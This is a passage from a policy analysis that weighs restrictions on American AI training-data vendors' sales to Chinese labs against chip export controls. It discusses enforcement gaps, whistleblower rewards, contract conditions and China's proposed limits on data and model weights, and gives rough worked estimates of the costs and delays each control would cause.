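Restricted chips can reach China through third countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes suspicions that the Singapore company Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Under BIS's November rule, data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies have to identify their end users, and Dagher would ask much the same of data vendors. But an inspector can check that a chip is still in a Malaysian data centre, whereas a Singapore startup that buys an environment can send a copy to Beijing in minutes and still have its own to show the inspector.

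A ban could at least make the startup's promises matter. The Data Security Program already requires Americans who sell bulk personal data to other foreign buyers to prohibit resale to China in their contracts and to report violations they learn of. A vendor that kept delivering new tasks could refuse the buyer's next order if the buyer broke the terms, leverage that a seller of finished files lacks.

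Vendors' foreign operations would be harder to control. Hovde found that several American companies run labelling operations in China specifically to serve Chinese customers. Local governments there offer cheap loans and office space, and some Chinese AI companies have to use data processed in mainland China. Sapien, based in San Francisco, employs many of its labellers in China. The Information reported that Mercor plans to open an Asian office, which suggests that this part of the business will grow.

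The existing program covers American companies and their foreign branches, but a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore counts as foreign. Americans may not knowingly direct such a subsidiary to make a forbidden sale, but the law does little to restrict local managers who make their own decisions. A ban on sales also wouldn't stop reviewers and project managers who know how to run a good data operation from leaving for a Chinese competitor.

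Copying would undo some of what the ban achieved. Suppose a vendor sells an environment to several American labs, and 20 organisations, counting subcontractors, end up with the files. If each has a 5% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A ban would matter most for widely sold products like this one, which are also the most likely to leak.

### Few customers, all of them well known

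Dagher's best reply to these objections is that vendors have only a few customers and know them well. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, reported that foundation model developers supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. An unknown company in Singapore that wanted thousands of expert-graded tasks would stand out.

A front company buying training data would stand out less in a few years. Mercor expects to earn more from startups and large ordinary companies than from foundation-model developers by 2028, and expects the developers' share of its revenue to fall below a third by 2030, according to 茄子. An investigator would then have to distinguish a bank testing its own chatbot from a front for Alibaba.

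Competitors also watch each other. Kulikova reports that in December the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Companies that lose contracts to a vendor have a strong incentive to report its suspicious clients to the Justice Department.

A simple calculation shows how likely discovery has to be. A vendor with a gross margin m on a sale worth V earns m × V, and IEEPA's civil fine can reach 2 × V. If the vendor cares only about money, the fine deters the sale when

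p > m / 2

where p is the chance that the government finds out and imposes the maximum. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so p would have to exceed about one in six. The threat of prison, or of losing American customers, would deter Mercor at much lower odds, since Chinese clients bring in 1% or 2% of its revenue. A small firm that lives on Chinese orders has less to lose, and a middleman abroad may never face the fine.

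Dagher proposes using existing whistleblower rewards to raise the odds of discovery. Whistleblowers can receive 10–30% of a fine, paid from a $300 million fund. If a vendor hid a $5 million sale and was fined $10 million, the informant could earn $1 million to $3 million. A contractor on $75 an hour would take about seven to twenty years of full-time work to earn that much. But the contractors who write the tasks may not know which lab ordered them, so the useful informants are the few sales and project staff who do.

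### Tying contracts to the choice of customers

McCaul's proposal, which would make vendors choose between US government work and clients that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, avoids most of the legal problems. The government can choose whom it buys from, so it doesn't need to declare an emergency or get around the Berman Amendment. Since 2020, it has similarly refused to sign contracts with companies that use Huawei equipment.

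The incentive is small, though. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes Surge's contracts with the US Army and Air Force as small and dates Mercor's government contract to July. Mercor might still give up its few Chinese clients in the hope of larger federal contracts, but AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers and would need a very good offer from the Pentagon to give that up. The proposal would therefore have the least effect on the vendors that Chinese labs rely on.

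A stricter version would also apply to the government's AI suppliers. A lab would be allowed to sell models to federal agencies only if its data vendors did no business with listed Chinese companies. Vendors that dealt with those companies would risk losing their largest customers, who supply about 91% of Mercor's revenue. This would probably end most direct sales quickly, but American labs would have to police their vendors and could lose a good supplier if one refused to comply.

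| Option | Whom it would move | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Dagher's ban under IEEPA | Every American vendor | Court challenges; subsidiaries abroad |
| Blacklisting more Chinese labs | Vendors that ship software | Mostly misses services; trade truce with Beijing |
| McCaul's condition on vendors' contracts | Vendors that value federal work more | Federal contracts are small |
| The same condition on labs that sell to the government | Vendors that depend on American labs | Burden on American labs |

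### What had moved by December 2026

Washington has acted on chips and threatened to act on model outputs, but it appears not to have limited data vendors' sales. In April Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctioning them through Commerce's blacklist and IEEPA (Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026)). The bill targets people who take data without permission, but the vendors' customers pay for theirs.

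In August two senators introduced four bills to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The Senate bills Tang describes in November concern chips, including one that would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China. On data, official action seems to have gone no further than the House committees' November recommendation that Congress examine the vendors' sales.

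A trade truce partly explains the caution. President Trump left for Asia on the day the November chip rule came out, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026. Declaring data sales to China a national emergency would be a much more public step than making a technical change to chip licences.

### China's proposed limits on data and model weights

China has considered controls of its own. Its commerce ministry asked companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting transfers of AI training data abroad and stopping foreign users from downloading the weights of China's most advanced models, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. Foreign customers could still use the models online. The ministry also asked about barring foreign companies such as TSMC from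 making advanced chips to Chinese designs, and about closer scrutiny of foreign takeovers. The measures could be included in the next revision of China's catalogue of restricted technologies.

Companies reportedly warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad. Moonshot and Alibaba used downloadable weights to win foreign users who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese server. Officials were still weighing the proposals in July, and Moonshot released another open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, in October.

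Dagher takes the consultations as a sign that Beijing regards training data as a strategic asset. The consultations are weak evidence that American labs need Chinese data, because governments also restrict things as a precaution or to have something to trade in negotiations.

The two proposals would harm the United States to very different degrees. A limit on data would do little harm to American frontier labs, which can already read the Chinese web and have no known dependence on Chinese vendors. However, Hovde warns that a rival could block access to important datasets and leave American models with blind spots. This is most plausible for Chinese patient records or factory recordings.

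A limit on weights would hurt more. Nvidia generated training data with Alibaba's open models, and many American researchers and small companies build on them. Lambert estimates that replacing the models would take at least six months, although weights that people have already downloaded would keep working. Beijing would also be helping the House committees, which want American companies to stop using Chinese models.

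China could retaliate outside AI. In 2025 Beijing's threats made Washington suspend its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, a much larger measure than a ban on about $500 million of data sales. On chips, Tang and Tran argue that Beijing keeps considerable leverage by deciding which American products it lets in. China could also close the labelling operations that American vendors run there, with little harm to its own labs if Chinese companies took over the staff.

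### Six inputs against the five tests

The table rates each input on the five tests for a chokepoint, assuming the rival is a Chinese lab trying to build a frontier model. "Strong" means the input passes the test well. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Input | Need | Few suppliers | Denial | Detection | Slow replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Strong | Strong, with allies' help | Partial | Strong | Strong |
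| Public text | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Synthetic data | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Outputs of American models | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Vendor data | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Domain data | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong |

An input works as a chokepoint only if it does reasonably well on every test, so the lowest rating in a row matters more than the average. Chips have no weak rating, though they score only partial on denial because of smuggling and the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. The November rule could raise that score, but Tang and Tran note that chips are hard to audit once they are in China.

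Vendor data is the only kind of data without a weak rating, so Dagher is right to single it out. Its partial rating on denial assumes a ban that courts uphold and that covers foreign subsidiaries. Otherwise the rating would be weak. The partial rating on need is the most uncertain entry in the table, because nobody has published a test comparing American vendors' tasks with Chinese ones.

Only a few companies supply the outputs of American models, but they have so far caught most campaigns to gather those outputs after the campaigns had already collected millions of replies. Domain data is a good chokepoint where rivals would have to fight a war or run a factory to replace it, but developers have built frontier models without most of it.

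### A year without vendors, or without chips

A worked example puts rough sizes on the difference. Take one large Chinese lab that loses either all its American vendor data or part of its imported chips for a year. The example makes these assumptions:

- The lab spends $83 million a year with American vendors, one sixth of the $500 million that Forbes reported for six labs. EconoTimes notes that this total covers more than RL environments, so $20 million buys 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each and the rest buys demonstrations, ratings and labelling.
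- 5% of the American vendors' work is faulty. For substitutes the share is 30–50%.
- The lab has computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. Nvidia chips, in China or rented abroad, supply 60% of it. No public source gives this share for any lab. It is a guess based on the CSIS count, in which more than half of the AI chips in China were Nvidia products.
- The lab uses 20% of its compute for its main training run and 80% for research.

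**Losing vendor data.** As in the section on vendors, the cost of a sound task is its price plus $2,400 of compute, divided by the share of tasks that are sound. An American task costs about $4,600. Guixingren reports that a complete workplace task costs about $1,500 to buy in China. If 30% of those tasks are faulty, each sound one costs about $5,600, and if half are faulty, $7,800. Replacing the tasks and the other vendor work, and paying $10 million for a team to check quality, would cost a Chinese lab between $40 million and $100 million more than it spends now.

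The delay depends on how much of the lab's progress comes from vendor data:

delay = v × (1 − q) × T / 2

Here v is the share of a year's progress that depends on the data, q is the share of the loss that substitutes cover from the start, and T is the number of months until they cover all of it. The factor of one half assumes that the gap closes steadily. Guixingren puts Chinese vendors six to twelve months behind, so T is 12 in the cautious case. If v is 20% and q is 50%, the delay is about 0.6 months. If v is 40% and the lab starts with no substitutes, the delay is 2.4 months. In a field that depends entirely on vendor data, such as some professional work, it would be three to six months.

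**Losing chips.** In Tadepalli's formula, research progress grows with research compute to the power 0.45. Suppose the lab loses half its Nvidia chips, which provide 30% of its total compute. If it protects the main training run, its research compute falls by 37.5%. By this formula, research then proceeds at 81% of its former speed, and the lab loses 2.3 months of progress over the year.

If the lab cuts everything equally, research slows less, losing 1.8 months, but the main training run is 30% smaller. Moonshot made its training about 2.5 times as efficient between K2 and K3, which were roughly a year apart. At that pace, making up for the smaller run takes another 4.7 months, for a total delay of 6.5 months.

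The cost of replacing the chips is harder to estimate. Assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and substitutes cost 50% more, the lab would pay about $260 million extra.

| Loss for one year | Extra cost of replacing everything | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All American vendor data | $40–100 million | 0.6–2.4 months |
| Half the Nvidia chips | About $260 million | 2.3–6.5 months if it finds no replacements |
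| All the Nvidia chips | About $530 million | 5.6–16 months if it finds no replacements |

Labs could probably buy replacement data within the year, but might not be able to replace lost chips. If six labs each lost 30,000 H100s, they would together need about 72,000 B300s to replace them, counting one B300 as two and a half H100s. The Institute for Progress expected Huawei's entire 2026 chip output to be equivalent to only 62,000 to 160,000 B300s.

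Cutting off all the Nvidia chips is also unrealistic, because Washington can't recall the ones already in China. It can restrict rentals and new purchases, so the middle row is the better guide to what a strict policy might achieve.

Most of these figures could be wrong by a factor of two, and labs that borrow each other's methods would lose less time than every row shows. The comparison between data and chips is more reliable than the individual figures. Vendor data would matter as much as the milder chip loss only if it accounted for nearly 40% of the lab's yearly progress and the lab started with no substitutes. A supporter of data controls who believes both could defend treating the two inputs alike.

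A data ban is also cheap for the side that imposes it. At Mercor's margin, American vendors would lose about $165 million a year in gross profit on $500 million of sales, while six labs like this one would pay $240 million to $600 million extra. But much of that extra spending would go to Chinese vendors, and after the ban ended they would still have the experience they had gained.

The two controls also reinforce each other. The lab might make up for missing data by moving a tenth of its original compute from research to generating and checking tasks. With all its chips, it would lose about 0.7 months of progress over a year. If it no longer had its Nvidia chips, the same tenth would be half of its remaining research compute, and the loss would rise to 1.7 months.
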